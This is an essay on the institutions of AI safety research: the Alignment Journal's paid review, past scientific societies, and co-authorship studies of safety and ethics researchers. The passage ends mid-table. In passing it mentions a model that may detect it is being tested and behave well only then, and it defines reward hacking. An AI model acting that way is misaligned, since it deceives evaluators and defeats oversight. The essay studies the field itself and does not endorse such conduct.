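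At the Alignment Journal, an author posts a preprint and then submits it. If the paper passes an initial screening, its title appears on the journal's website and any researcher can volunteer to review it. An editor chooses the reviewers, who discuss the paper privately and anonymously with its authors. The journal planned to publish the reviewers' names by default if the paper was accepted.

One reviewer also writes a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' summary and describes what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it. Authors don't have to agree with this text, but they can withdraw the paper if they find it unacceptable. The organisers tried reviewer abstracts in the proceedings of a 2025 ILIAD conference on mathematical approaches to alignment and saw very little conflict. A reader in another field learns far more from such a text than from knowing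 that the paper was accepted, or from a forum post's score.

Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, which is unusual. It gave a possible scale of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if submitted a week early. The organisers thought about $3,000 a paper was reasonable, given that the research behind a typical American paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000. Payment may attract experts with no loyalty to AI safety, whose opinions would best answer the charge of insularity. But some government researchers can't accept payment, and the organisers admit that outsiders might see it as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.

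Eight senior editors control what Alignment Journal publishes, and seven advisers offer guidance. According to the journal, the editors include professors at Stanford and University College London, as well as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-chairs AAAI's alignment track. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These boards have closer ties to universities than the forum's reputation suggests.

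The journal's scope is narrow. A paper's main claim must still matter without its particular model, dataset or benchmark, as a theorem would. Editors will reject most benchmark papers, and evaluations that add nothing to theory, without sending them to reviewers. They are also unlikely to consider work on governance, ethics or how people use AI. This makes sense for a small journal that has to judge its papers well, and a few months' delay harms theory less than other work. But it excludes much of AI safety, including many of the experiments on scheming that worry critics. The journal does welcome rigorous studies of misbehaviour in leading models, and refutations of published results. However, the organisers said in *An Alignment Journal coming soon* that they did not yet plan to publish replications of experiments, one of the checks that Navaie found missing.

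One reader of that announcement said its wording seemed aimed at LessWrong readers rather than researchers in general, citing phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". The organisers replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language.

The journal is not yet a separate legal entity, though the plan is for it to become an independent non-profit eventually. For now it belongs to Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that acts as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing the journal's money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research. These arrangements spared the journal's founders much of the paperwork of setting up a new society.

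The journal first took submissions by invitation only, then opened to everyone on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. That day its home page showed no published papers and four under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. It is unclear whether the journal has published any papers since. The organisers had hoped to take their first submissions in April at the earliest, and they want to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can handle would grow by about a fifth in that time. No one can tell whether paid reviewers can work that fast until some papers have gone through the whole process.

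### What members would add

Between them, the forum and the journal do some of what a professional society does:

| Function | Alignment Forum | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | Comments, often within hours | None during review |
| Judgement of research | Votes and comments | Editors and paid reviewers |
| Permanent record | Posts that authors can edit | A fixed, citable version |
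| Prizes | A running score for each member | Planned awards for the best papers |
| Annual meeting | None | None, though one could be added |
| Choice of leaders | The site's managers decide | Senior editors approve and remove one another |
| Speaking for the field | No mandate | No mandate |

The lack of a meeting matters because society members value meetings about as much as journals. ILIAD, which helps run the journal, holds its own conferences, but they may not offer much to people outside mathematical alignment research.

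Because neither venue has voting members, a researcher who disagrees with the people who run it can only try to persuade them. For example, an AI governance specialist who thinks the journal should accept papers on international agreements can suggest this to the organisers, but the senior editors decide by consensus. If a society ran the journal, the specialist could stand for office or vote for someone sympathetic. The journal's founders say they want it to belong to the field, and they plan to adopt a formal system of governance, but they haven't yet said whether authors or reviewers will have a vote.

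Editors who don't answer to a society can reject a popular researcher's paper without worrying about elections, and they can change the rules for reviewers in a week. Researchers can also start with a journal and found a society later, as strategic management scholars did.

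## Must a field agree on its subject first?

AI safety researchers disagree about what their field includes, which is a reason to put off founding a society for it. A society has a statement of purpose, a journal with a stated scope and prizes for the best papers, so somebody has to decide early what counts as AI safety and what good work looks like.

If AI safety researchers had founded a society in 2014, they would have picked editors who knew the theory of the time, much of which dealt with idealised agents pursuing mathematically specified goals. Students would have learned to write papers those editors liked, and some would have become editors themselves. When large language models arrived a few years later, a researcher who wanted to experiment on them might have had to persuade people who had built their careers on theorems.

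Supporters of an early society can reply that its members need to agree only on a problem. Doctors who join a cancer society don't have to share a theory of what causes cancer. AI safety researchers could similarly organise around preventing harm from AI and argue about methods within the society. Older fields offer the best evidence on whether this works.

### Kuhn's pattern and its exception

Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences mature seems to support waiting for agreement. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he describes research on electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of the subject as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and repulsion was a sort of mechanical rebound, while others thought the two were equally fundamental. Those who thought of electricity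 as a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar helped win over most electricians, who could then stop arguing about fundamentals and do more detailed experiments.

According to Kuhn, a group that accepts its first paradigm also defines its field more strictly and ignores people who refuse to accept the paradigm. The group has usually also formed specialist journals and societies and claimed a place in the curriculum. He limits this pattern to the period from roughly 1810 until journals and societies began to carry prestige of their own, shortly before he wrote. AAAI and the Strategic Management Society were both founded after his book came out in 1962, so the pattern need not hold for them.

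Kuhn also makes an exception for fields such as medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an external social need. AI safety seems to belong with these, because nobody would have started the field if AI systems could do no harm. Some of its research fits less well, since an interpretability researcher may want to know how a neural network stores a fact whether or not anyone is in danger. The need for AI safety is also more disputed than the need for medicine, because patients know they are ill, while many people doubt that the worst harms from AI will ever happen.

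The exception suggests that a field like AI safety may well form a society before its researchers agree on theory, but it doesn't show that doing so is harmless. Henry VIII founded a college for London's physicians in 1518, when they still learned medicine from the works of Galen, a second-century Greek doctor. In 1559 the college summoned the physician John Geynes for suggesting that Galen had made mistakes, and admitted him only after he signed a retraction. But the college could stop people from practising in London, while a voluntary society of researchers could do little worse to dissenters than reject their papers.

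Kuhn's history also contains an argument against waiting. The electricians who invented the Leyden jar had committed to a theory of electricity as a fluid, which was partly wrong, and Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's maxim that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion". A society with a definite but mistaken programme might therefore learn more than one that accepts everything. But the fluid theorists were only one school among several, and they had no society that could make the others follow them. Small groups of AI safety researchers can likewise commit to an unproven theory, inside a broad society or without one.

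### How much researchers depend on one another

The sociologist Richard Whitley, whose definition of a field appeared in the reply to Hambrick and Chen, compares fields on two scales rather than asking only whether researchers share a paradigm. The first scale in his book *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) is task uncertainty, which is how hard it is to know what a piece of research will produce, what the result means and which problems deserve priority. The second is mutual dependence, which is how much researchers need one another's results and approval to make a reputation.

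In postwar physics, task uncertainty was low because physicists trusted the same techniques, and mutual dependence was high because they had to convince the same colleagues that their work mattered. Whitley put management studies near the other extreme and called it a "fragmented adhocracy". Its results are open to several interpretations, and a scholar can succeed by impressing one group of colleagues, or even the business press, without persuading the rest of the field.

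Task uncertainty is high in AI safety. A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have detected that it was being tested. Mutual dependence varies more. Interpretability researchers use one another's tools, and many experimenters rely on models from the same few companies, but a specialist in international agreements can have a successful career without convincing anyone in either group.

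If Whitley is right, a field like this will be loosely organised whatever its founders intend. The Academy of Management has lasted for decades in such a field by giving different groups their own divisions rather than holding them all to one standard. A society could impose a single approach more easily if it controlled something researchers couldn't get elsewhere, such as jobs, grants or access to the best models. AI companies and large donors control much more of this than IASEAI does, so they probably have more power than a new society to settle the field's methods too early.

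### A problem that geneticists could already test

The Environmental Mutagen Society (EMS) is one of the clearest examples of a society built around a problem. Frickel (2004), in *Chemical Consequences*, traces it to a small circle around Alexander Hollaender that included scientists from Oak Ridge, Harvard, the University of Wisconsin and American health agencies. To start the society in 1969, they needed a lawyer, a gift of 110 shares in an oil company, and a hasty survey showing that colleagues wanted such a society. According to *Reflections on the Origins and Evolution of Genetic Toxicology and the Environmental Mutagen Society*, it was chartered to encourage the study of mutagens (agents that cause mutations) in the human environment, especially where they might affect public health.

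By the end of that year the EMS had 276 members. Their addresses included 31 departments or disciplines, from entomology to paediatrics. The 24 officers and councillors were less varied, and came mainly from genetics and closely related parts of biology.

These leaders agreed on much more than a problem. Geneticists had used chemicals to produce mutations in the laboratory for more than two decades. They had biochemical theories of how the chemicals worked and reliable ways of detecting the damage, but most of them had not treated the chemicals as a danger to the public. The EMS is therefore weaker evidence for organising without a shared paradigm than it first appears, because its founders already shared most of one.

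In 1970 some council members of the Environmental Mutagen Society (EMS) suggested widening its scope to cover cancer, birth defects or other long-term effects of chemicals. Others worried that this might "dilute the genetic thrust of EMS", and the council repeatedly put the idea aside. Frickel finds no technical or theoretical reason for the narrower scope, but it left the subject to geneticists, who knew how to study it.

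Although the society defined its subject strictly, it was easy to join. Membership cost $10 a year and did not require a degree in genetics, and the number of members rose from 87 to 452 in the year to June 1970. Frickel argues that the strict definition helped bring geneticists and toxicologists together by giving them a common set of methods.

Over the next few years the field agreed more on practice than on theory. Researchers developed roughly 200 test systems between 1971 and 1986. A 1976 American law added mutation tests to the requirements for new chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued standard protocols two years later. But a chemical that damages bacterial DNA may do nothing to a person, because the human body processes it differently. James Crow, a geneticist in Hollaender's circle, later wrote that there was still "no reliable way" to infer the effect on future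 generations' well-being from a measurement of DNA damage.

The council's decision about scope had less effect than either side probably expected. In 1973 the biochemist Bruce Ames argued that carcinogens are mutagens, and quick, cheap mutation tests became a popular way to screen chemicals for cancer risk. The founders' main concern, damage that parents pass on to their children, gradually received less attention. The council had misjudged what would matter, much as critics of early societies would predict, but researchers took up cancer anyway, probably because regulators and funders cared more about it.

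The field became less distinct as its methods spread. In a 2004 oral history from the NIH, the American government's medical research agency, a scientist said genetic toxicology had found its way "into the fabric of toxicology". The EMS survived, and its membership stayed around 1,000 for most of two decades.

### A society that could not define risk

The Society for Risk Analysis began with Robert Cumming, an Oak Ridge scientist and EMS member. According to *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000* (Deisler and Schwing, 2020), he at first wanted only a journal. Editors of cancer biology journals seldom welcomed papers on, say, how to weigh a pesticide's benefits against a small chance of cancer, so risk researchers often had to settle for reports that few libraries held.

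Cumming spent much of 1979 asking scientists whether they would support a journal. On 1 October eleven people met at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington to plan it. Some feared that researchers would lose control of the journal if a publisher owned it. Gary Flamm, of the Food and Drug Administration, suggested that they form a society to own it, and most agreed. They drafted the society's constitution by marking up a copy of the Society of Toxicology's. Hollaender and three others signed the articles of incorporation in August 1980. By the first annual meeting, in June 1981, the society had 443 paying members.

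The founders agreed that risk was a subject for several disciplines and that research on it needed an outlet, but they agreed on little else. At the October meeting they proposed to concentrate on human health and safety, and could not decide whether to include research on how people perceive risks. A year later Cumming described a society that would cover engineering, psychology, economics, philosophy and government regulation as well as health. Even so, members complained at the first annual meeting that the programme had too few behavioural scientists.

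They also could not agree on what "risk" meant. If a dam has a one in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and killing 500 people, one analyst might say that the risk is one in 1,000. Another might multiply the two numbers and get an average of half a death a year, and a third might object that both have ignored how frightened people downstream are. Soon after its founding, the society set up a committee to define the word. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a textbook chapter, quotes the risk researcher Stan Kaplan's recollection that the committee worked for four years and then gave up. It suggested that authors choose their own definitions and explain them clearly.

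Members of the Society for Risk Analysis never really came to agree on theory. The society records that its members unanimously approved a vision statement in 1993, after three years of debate. The statement defines risk analysis by listing its parts, such as assessment, communication, management and policy, so members could vote for it without agreeing on what risk is. The society was still working on its vocabulary in 2018, when an expert group of eleven updated the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018).

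The society managed well enough despite this. It has published its journal since 1981 and set up strong sections in Europe and Japan. In its early years it also resembled AI safety more closely than the EMS did, because its founders had no common training and often felt cut off from the disciplines they came from. But Deisler and Schwing were long-standing members the society had asked to write its history, and they may not have dwelt on the problems the disagreement caused. Results must be harder to compare when each author can define risk differently.

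These two cases, like the Cognitive Science Society, founded in 1979 to study the mind, show that a society can last for decades without a shared theory. They can't show that societies built around a problem usually succeed, because those that fold after three years rarely get a written history. The two cases also aren't independent, since Cumming looked for support at an EMS meeting and the societies shared an executive secretary. Both grew while new American laws on pollution and chemicals were creating jobs for their members.

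### Defining AI safety by harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a shared problem that could unite the field. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. This definition covers biased software and leaks of private data as well as AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape human control.

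Their definition still leaves out a good deal of AI ethics. For example, a philosopher might argue that a bank owes rejected loan applicants an explanation, even if giving one would not improve its decisions. That argument has little to do with preventing harm. The definition also excludes research on using AI to improve political representation.

Many AI safety researchers would probably accept the definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that in practice they often use a narrower one. They cite definitions and mission statements. The AI Alignment Forum, for example, says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. A 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defines safety research as making machine learning more beneficial, but with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Other authors treat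 AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of working out how a system might fail and how likely that is. This view could exclude most philosophy and law.

A set of quotations can't establish how common these habits are. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar's review of the peer-reviewed literature suggests that researchers are less preoccupied with catastrophe than their mission statements imply. One of the quotations is from a passage by the researcher Richard Ngo on "AGI safety" (AGI is AI that can do most of what people can). Harding and Kirk-Giannini take it to be about AI safety as a whole, but Ngo may have been describing a narrower subject.

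They argue that the boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and which of them governments consult. These effects become stronger once journals, conferences, funders and university departments adopt the boundaries. Their list does not include professional societies, but most societies run a journal and a conference, so the warning applies to them too.

It is a warning about narrow institutions, though, not early ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social harms and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, and would create new venues if the existing ones can't accommodate both. Their example of the Alignment Forum even counts against waiting, because a fairly narrow idea of the field developed there without any elected officers.

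To make a practical case for the wide definition, they compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects and expert advisers only by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. The second chooses the same way but considers only catastrophic harm, and the third considers only engineering. The first community does best because the others may pass over a project that would have prevented more harm.

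That conclusion is almost true by definition. A real society with a wide charter would have committees with favourite subjects and a limited number of conference slots, so it might prevent less harm than a small group working on a single danger. In later essays Kuhn defended specialisation on similar grounds, arguing that specialists make progress partly by ignoring the problems of neighbouring fields.

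Harding and Kirk-Giannini are more convincing when they point out that different harms can have the same cause. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. A technique for removing one from the data may well work for the other, and researchers who never meet could easily spend years inventing it independently.

### A wide charter or a narrow one

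A narrow charter can limit either the harms a society covers or the methods its members use. The table shows how a wide charter and each kind of narrow charter would apply to three invented research projects.

| Project | Wide: any harm from AI | Narrow: catastrophic harm only | Narrow: engineering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experiment on whether a model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested | Included | Included | Included |
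| An audit of how often hiring software wrongly rejects older applicants | Included | Excluded | Included |
| A proposal for governments to license the training of the largest models | Included | Included | Excluded |

The experiment fits all three charters, but under the catastrophic-harm charter its author might have to argue that the result will still hold for much more powerful models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could then report similar experiments and only the one with this argument would count as AI safety. People who already worry about catastrophe are the most likely to add it, so the requirement would tend to keep out newcomers who might question the field's assumptions.

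A society with the wide charter would need several sets of reviewers, as IASEAI does. The Alignment Journal has largely avoided this by focusing on theory. A narrow society could expect more of its reviewers, but it would leave out people who could reasonably claim to belong. The hiring auditor could still publish at FAccT, but would have no vote in a body that officials might treat as the authority on harm from AI.

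Founders who are unsure could start narrow and widen the charter later. Cumming and his colleagues broadened their plans before they had any members to consult. Narrowing a society is harder, because it means telling paying members that their work no longer belongs. But the leaders of a narrow society may be reluctant to widen it, as the EMS council was in 1970, because newcomers could eventually outvote them.

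The Society for Risk Analysis kept its wide scope and later added specialty groups for different kinds of risk analysts. An AI safety society could do the same, with separate reviewers for each subject and one set of elected officers. Hiring auditors and alignment theorists might then both be members, even if they don't read each other's papers.

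## Effects on exchange between disciplines

Some people who welcome IASEAI hope it will get safety and ethics researchers working together, but shared membership may achieve little if members don't read each other's papers. A separate society could also reduce exchange with other fields, because researchers with their own journal and annual meeting have less reason to read other journals or attend other meetings. Other fields offer some evidence on whether societies increase or reduce exchange, mostly from counts of where researchers publish and with whom.

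### Cognitive science and its psychologists

Cognitive science is the study of the mind and intelligence, and draws on psychology, AI, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. Allan Collins, Don Norman, Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977. Two were AI researchers and the other two were psychologists who leaned towards AI. Collins, Norman and Schank incorporated the Cognitive Science Society in 1979.

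Forty years later, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) asked in *What happened to cognitive science?* whether these disciplines had merged into one. They used four indicators:

- the departments of the people who wrote the journal's 1,020 articles from 2000 onwards;
- the journals that *Cognitive Science* cited, and those that cited it, in 2000, 2007 and 2014;
- the disciplines in which staff at the field's four PhD-granting departments had trained;
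- the courses that 33 North American institutions required for a bachelor's degree in cognitive science.

*Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020), by two of the team and three of their commentators, summarises the results. Most of the journal's authors worked in psychology, and the journals it exchanged citations with were increasingly dominated by cognitive psychology. Psychologists were also overrepresented among the staff of the four departments. The 33 degrees shared no required course, and none clearly required any anthropology. Núñez and colleagues concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the field's research, and that cognitive science had failed to become a coherent discipline.

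Psychology also dominates in other counts, though to differing degrees. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) looked at the journal's first two issues from one year in each decade. *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science* (Cooper, 2019) used the fields that authors named when they submitted a paper. A later study, *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, went back to using authors' departments.

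| Source | What it counts | Period | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentner | Authors in two issues | 1978 | about 25% |
| Gentner | Authors in two issues | 2008 | over 50% |
| Cooper | Submissions that name psychology | 2002–06 | 78.0% |
| Cooper | Submissions that name psychology | 2015–19 | 70.7% |
| *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* | Authors' departments | 2012–22 | over 50% |

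Cooper's percentages are higher partly because an author could name several fields. In the earlier period, psychology, linguistics and AI totaled about 125% of submissions, so many authors must have named at least two of them. By 2015–19 the total was about 108%. Fewer papers may have crossed disciplines, or authors may have been pairing psychology with a field outside these three. The largest change was in AI and computer science, which fell from 25.3% of submissions to 11.6%.

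### Was it ever meant to be one discipline?

Gentner accepts the figures but denies that they show failure. On this view, cognitive science never needed a single theory and would have been worse off with one. In the 1980s some researchers began to model the mind with artificial neural networks, contrary to the field's early assumption that thinking works by manipulating symbols. The arguments were fierce, but the society's journal and conference included both sides. A field already committed to one framework might have excluded the newcomers, as AI did for a while.

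Gentner also asked two of the founders what they had intended. Norman said he had definitely not expected a single coherent view of cognition. Collins said he and his colleagues had simply thought AI, psychology and computational linguistics dealt with related issues and could use a common journal. Both were recalling decisions from forty years earlier and had just read an article that called the result a failure. But Cooper also says that many early researchers never wanted a unified field.

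A society can therefore help disciplines exchange ideas without merging them. Gentner compares cognitive scientists to people with six different languages who gather to solve a common problem. Nobody expects them to invent a seventh language, but each can learn one or two of the others. By that standard, the lack of a common degree matters little, but psychology's dominance is a serious problem because it leaves fewer people from other disciplines to learn from. Gentner agrees entirely with Núñez on this point.

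Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objects to the citation analysis. Núñez and colleagues sorted journals into a tree that puts each journal on one branch. A journal that draws on psychology and linguistics has to be placed with one or the other, so the method can't easily show that it connects them. As Schunn reads the trees, the main cognitive science journals formed a tighter group between 2000 and 2014 and moved further from the traditional psychology journals, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that psychology had absorbed them. Schunn also thinks the variety among departments may be sensible. A small department can't be strong in six disciplines, and if every department relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt them all.

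The findings also depend on the journal studied. The society has published a second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, since 2009. *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) examined the 42 themed collections that appeared there in its first ten years. Thirteen included some anthropology, the discipline that had almost disappeared from the older journal. About 12% of the collections' articles (55 of 442) dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods.

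Bender's explanation is that the older journal can publish only what people send it, and that perhaps ten to a hundred times as many psychologists as anthropologists might contribute. The newer journal's editors seek out neglected work and ask for a range of perspectives in each collection. Bender, who wants anthropology back in the field, searched for anthropological terms and did not measure psychology's share of the authors. Still, the comparison suggests that editors can counteract the effect of a lopsided membership by commissioning papers.

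### How much of this was the society's doing

Núñez and colleagues set out to describe a field, and their data provide little evidence about the effect of its society. Measuring that effect would require knowing what psychologists and linguists would have done without the society. They might have met just as often at existing conferences, or hardly at all.

Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2014), in *Interdisciplinarity at the journal and specialty level*, traced the references in the journal *Cognitive Science* over three decades. They found that the journal built up an interdisciplinary space in the 1980s and kept an interdisciplinary outlook in the 1990s, then moved back towards cognitive psychology in the 2000s. The Cognitive Science Society existed throughout, so its existence alone can't explain both the rise and the fall. Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998), in *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity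 in the Cognitive Science Society*, had found that psychology and computer science were already dominant. They also found that 30–50% of recent work in the journal and at the annual meeting combined disciplines, and that this proportion had been growing.

The society's leaders must have known about the problem. The organisers of its 1997 conference acknowledged a general perception that the meeting had become "rather narrow". The following year eleven people published a short response to Schunn's figures, *Efforts to Encourage Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society* (Greeno, Clancey and colleagues, 1998). The organisers of the 2019 meeting tried again to attract the minority disciplines, according to *A Cognitive Reformation*, written by one of the meeting's chairs. According to slides that the Cognitive Science Society (2025) put on its website, the field still falls short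 of its interdisciplinary goals because of training in a single discipline.

Much of this was beyond the society's control. Universities employ far more psychologists than anthropologists, and many AI researchers went to companies where nobody paid them to study human cognition. But the society does choose its reviewers, and Gentner complains that they insisted on experiments with human subjects, even for papers whose contribution was a computer model or an analysis of texts. A linguist or an AI researcher who gets that response once or twice will probably send the next paper elsewhere, which leaves psychologists with an even larger share of the reviewing.

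If technical researchers came to do most of the reviewing at IASEAI, they could easily ask a legal scholar for experiments.

### Human-computer interaction had several hosts

Human-computer interaction developed mainly within older associations. The Human Factors Society, whose members studied how people operate machines, set up a group on computer systems in 1972. ACM's group, SIGCHI, followed in 1982. Business-school researchers who studied computers in organisations had their own conferences and journals, and the Association for Information Systems set up a human-computer interaction group for them in 2001.

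Jonathan Grudin, who has worked in the field since the 1980s, describes in *Three Faces of Human-Computer Interaction* (2005) how these groups failed to come together despite several attempts. They studied different people. Human factors specialists dealt mostly with operators who had to use a machine for their job, such as data-entry clerks, for whom saving a second per record was worth a lot. SIGCHI's members were more interested in people who could choose whether to use a program and might give up on it within minutes. The business-school researchers cared most about managers and the organisation as a whole.

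They also used the same words differently. To a computer scientist, "implementing" a system meant writing the code, while in a business school it meant getting an organisation to adopt the finished product. The "user" in an information systems paper could be a manager who read the printouts but never touched the keyboard.

Different publishing customs probably did more damage. SIGCHI's conference rejected most submissions, and computer scientists treated its papers as finished publications. Researchers in the other two groups presented early work at conferences and saved the final version for a journal. A business-school researcher therefore had to write a journal-quality paper for SIGCHI's conference, and the paper then counted little toward promotion. The Human Factors Society helped with the early SIGCHI conferences, but the two communities soon drifted apart.

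Joining established associations brought psychologists and designers in human-computer interaction into regular contact with computer scientists at ACM, but it also left the field divided along the lines of its host associations. Bo and colleagues note that even within the computing branch, it took deliberate advocacy to win acceptance for qualitative methods. Grudin's account is a participant's history without counts of co-authors or citations, so we can't say whether these groups ended up further apart than the disciplines of cognitive science.

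AI safety could divide in a similar way if its alignment researchers settled at AAAI, its security researchers at IEEE and its lawyers at FAccT.

### What happens when a conference is cancelled

Neither history can show whether meetings cause people to work together. Two researchers who attend the same conference usually have similar interests, so they might have written a paper together anyway. To separate the effect of meeting from that of shared interests, we need cases where something unrelated to their work kept researchers from meeting.

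In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was complete and people had made their plans, so the storm prevented meetings between political scientists who had intended to attend. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation to measure how much a conference contributes to collaboration. They analysed the published and working papers of 17,468 academics, according to The Iceberg's summary of the same name.

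*Lost in the storm*, in Times Higher Education, reports a calculation that the people due to attend a cancelled conference would have later produced 624 joint papers if it had gone ahead. They published 548, about 12% fewer, which is a sizeable effect for a single meeting of a few days. Conferences also seem to match co-authors better, leading to papers in higher-ranked journals. *Tempest-tossed data show conferences' impact*, also in Times Higher Education, describes a companion study of more than 15,000 conference papers, which found that presenting a paper at a conference makes it more likely to find readers.

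The losses were largest among people who worked far apart but on closely related subjects. This makes sense, because colleagues in the same building can meet without a conference, and people with nothing in common have little to write about together. It also means the meeting mainly connected political scientists with others like themselves. The study shows that an annual meeting creates collaborations, but it is much weaker evidence that one would create them between disciplines.

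### An experiment with medical researchers

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues studied the same question in an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017). "Search costs" are the time and effort it takes to find a suitable collaborator. About 400 researchers interested in a grant for medical imaging came to an event where they could learn about one another's work. The organisers randomly assigned them to different 90-minute sessions, so chance determined which pairs were in the same room.

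Two researchers in the same session had a 0.28% chance of applying for the grant together, 75% higher than the 0.16% chance for two researchers in different sessions. The researchers had trouble finding each other even though they worked in the same university system and often in the same city. Both probabilities are low because most pairs of strangers never work together, even if they meet.

The effect was larger for pairs in the same specialisation. A follow-up by Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, *Engineering Serendipity* (2021), tracked the participants' publications for six years and found that meeting led to more joint papers when two people's interests already overlapped somewhat. But people from the same field cited each other less after meeting, perhaps because they were competitors.

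These results suggest that a safety society's conference would mostly produce new partnerships among safety researchers. To get them working with lawyers or ethicists, the organisers would probably have to choose people whose problems overlap and put them in the same small room. For example, a researcher who tests chatbots for harmful advice and a psychologist who studies emotional dependence would have something to discuss, while an expert on copyright and a specialist in agent theory might not.

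### Who writes with whom in safety and ethics

A body like IASEAI most obviously tries to connect the neighbouring fields of AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, AAAI, FAccT, AIES and the main natural language processing conferences. They then used keywords, followed by a language model, to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors.

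The keywords also determined each paper's field. For example, "reward hacking" (an AI system earning a high score without doing what its designers wanted) counted towards safety, and "disparate impact" (a decision rule hurting one group more than another) counted towards ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, had both safety and ethics keywords. The co-authorship network covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

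Within that network, 83.1% of ties joined two authors in the same field, and the other 16.9% joined a safety author to an ethics author. Whether 16.9% is low depends on the share expected if authors chose their partners at random. That share is 2p(1−p), where p is the share of authors in safety, because either author in a tie could be the one in safety.

The network has 1,233 authors who wrote only on safety and 1,003 who wrote only on ethics. The safety-only fraction of these authors, p, is 1,233 divided by 2,236, or about 0.55. The expected share is therefore 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 49%. The observed share is roughly a third of that.

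The calculation leaves out the 2,328 authors (51% of the network) who used keywords from both lists. It is unclear how the study classified their ties. If the groups were strictly separated by keyword, an author who wrote only on safety could not have co-written a paper with one who wrote only on ethics, because that paper would have moved at least one of them into the mixed group. The 16.9% must therefore come from a looser sorting, perhaps by which keywords an author used more.

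The comparison doesn't depend much on this. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. If every tie joins members of these two groups, these percentages imply that safety researchers made up about 55% of the endpoints of all ties, so the expected share of ties between the groups is again about 49%. It would still be 32% if safety researchers made up four-fifths of the network.

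A bigger problem is that the same papers determine both the ties between authors and the field each author is assigned to. Suppose two students write a couple of papers together on reward hacking and publish nothing else. The study will necessarily record them as two safety researchers with a tie between them. This must raise the share of ties within each field, though nobody knows by how much. One could correct for it by classifying each author only on papers written without the other.

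Random choice of co-authors is also an unrealistic standard. People write papers with colleagues and supervisors who work on similar things, so any two specialties in computer science would fall short of it. Without the same calculation for other pairs of specialties, such as computer vision and natural language processing, we can't tell whether the gap between safety and ethics is unusually wide.

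### A few people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also traced how co-authorship connects the two fields. If a safety researcher has written with someone who has written with an ethics researcher, the path between them has two steps. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths from safety to ethics. The top 5% were on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people who might retire or lose interest.

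Their own checks weaken this conclusion. When they shuffled the field labels and left the network unchanged, the top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of the paths. So most of the concentration comes from some extremely well-connected authors, as in many research networks, and has little to do with safety and ethics. Deleting the 100 best-connected authors cut the top group's share to zero, but it did the same with shuffled labels.

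The distances between researchers also suggest a less severe divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics could do so, and 23.6% within safety. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in their own field. AI ethics may itself be divided into small groups.

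Measuring co-authorship also misses people who read and borrow from one another's work without writing together. The study covers only conference papers, so it leaves out most of what alignment researchers post on forums.

### Whether the two fields discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers say. They collected 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES to represent ethics. For safety, they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their earlier collection, for a total of 1,780 papers. A language model then scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They divided the results into four modes:

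| Mode | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
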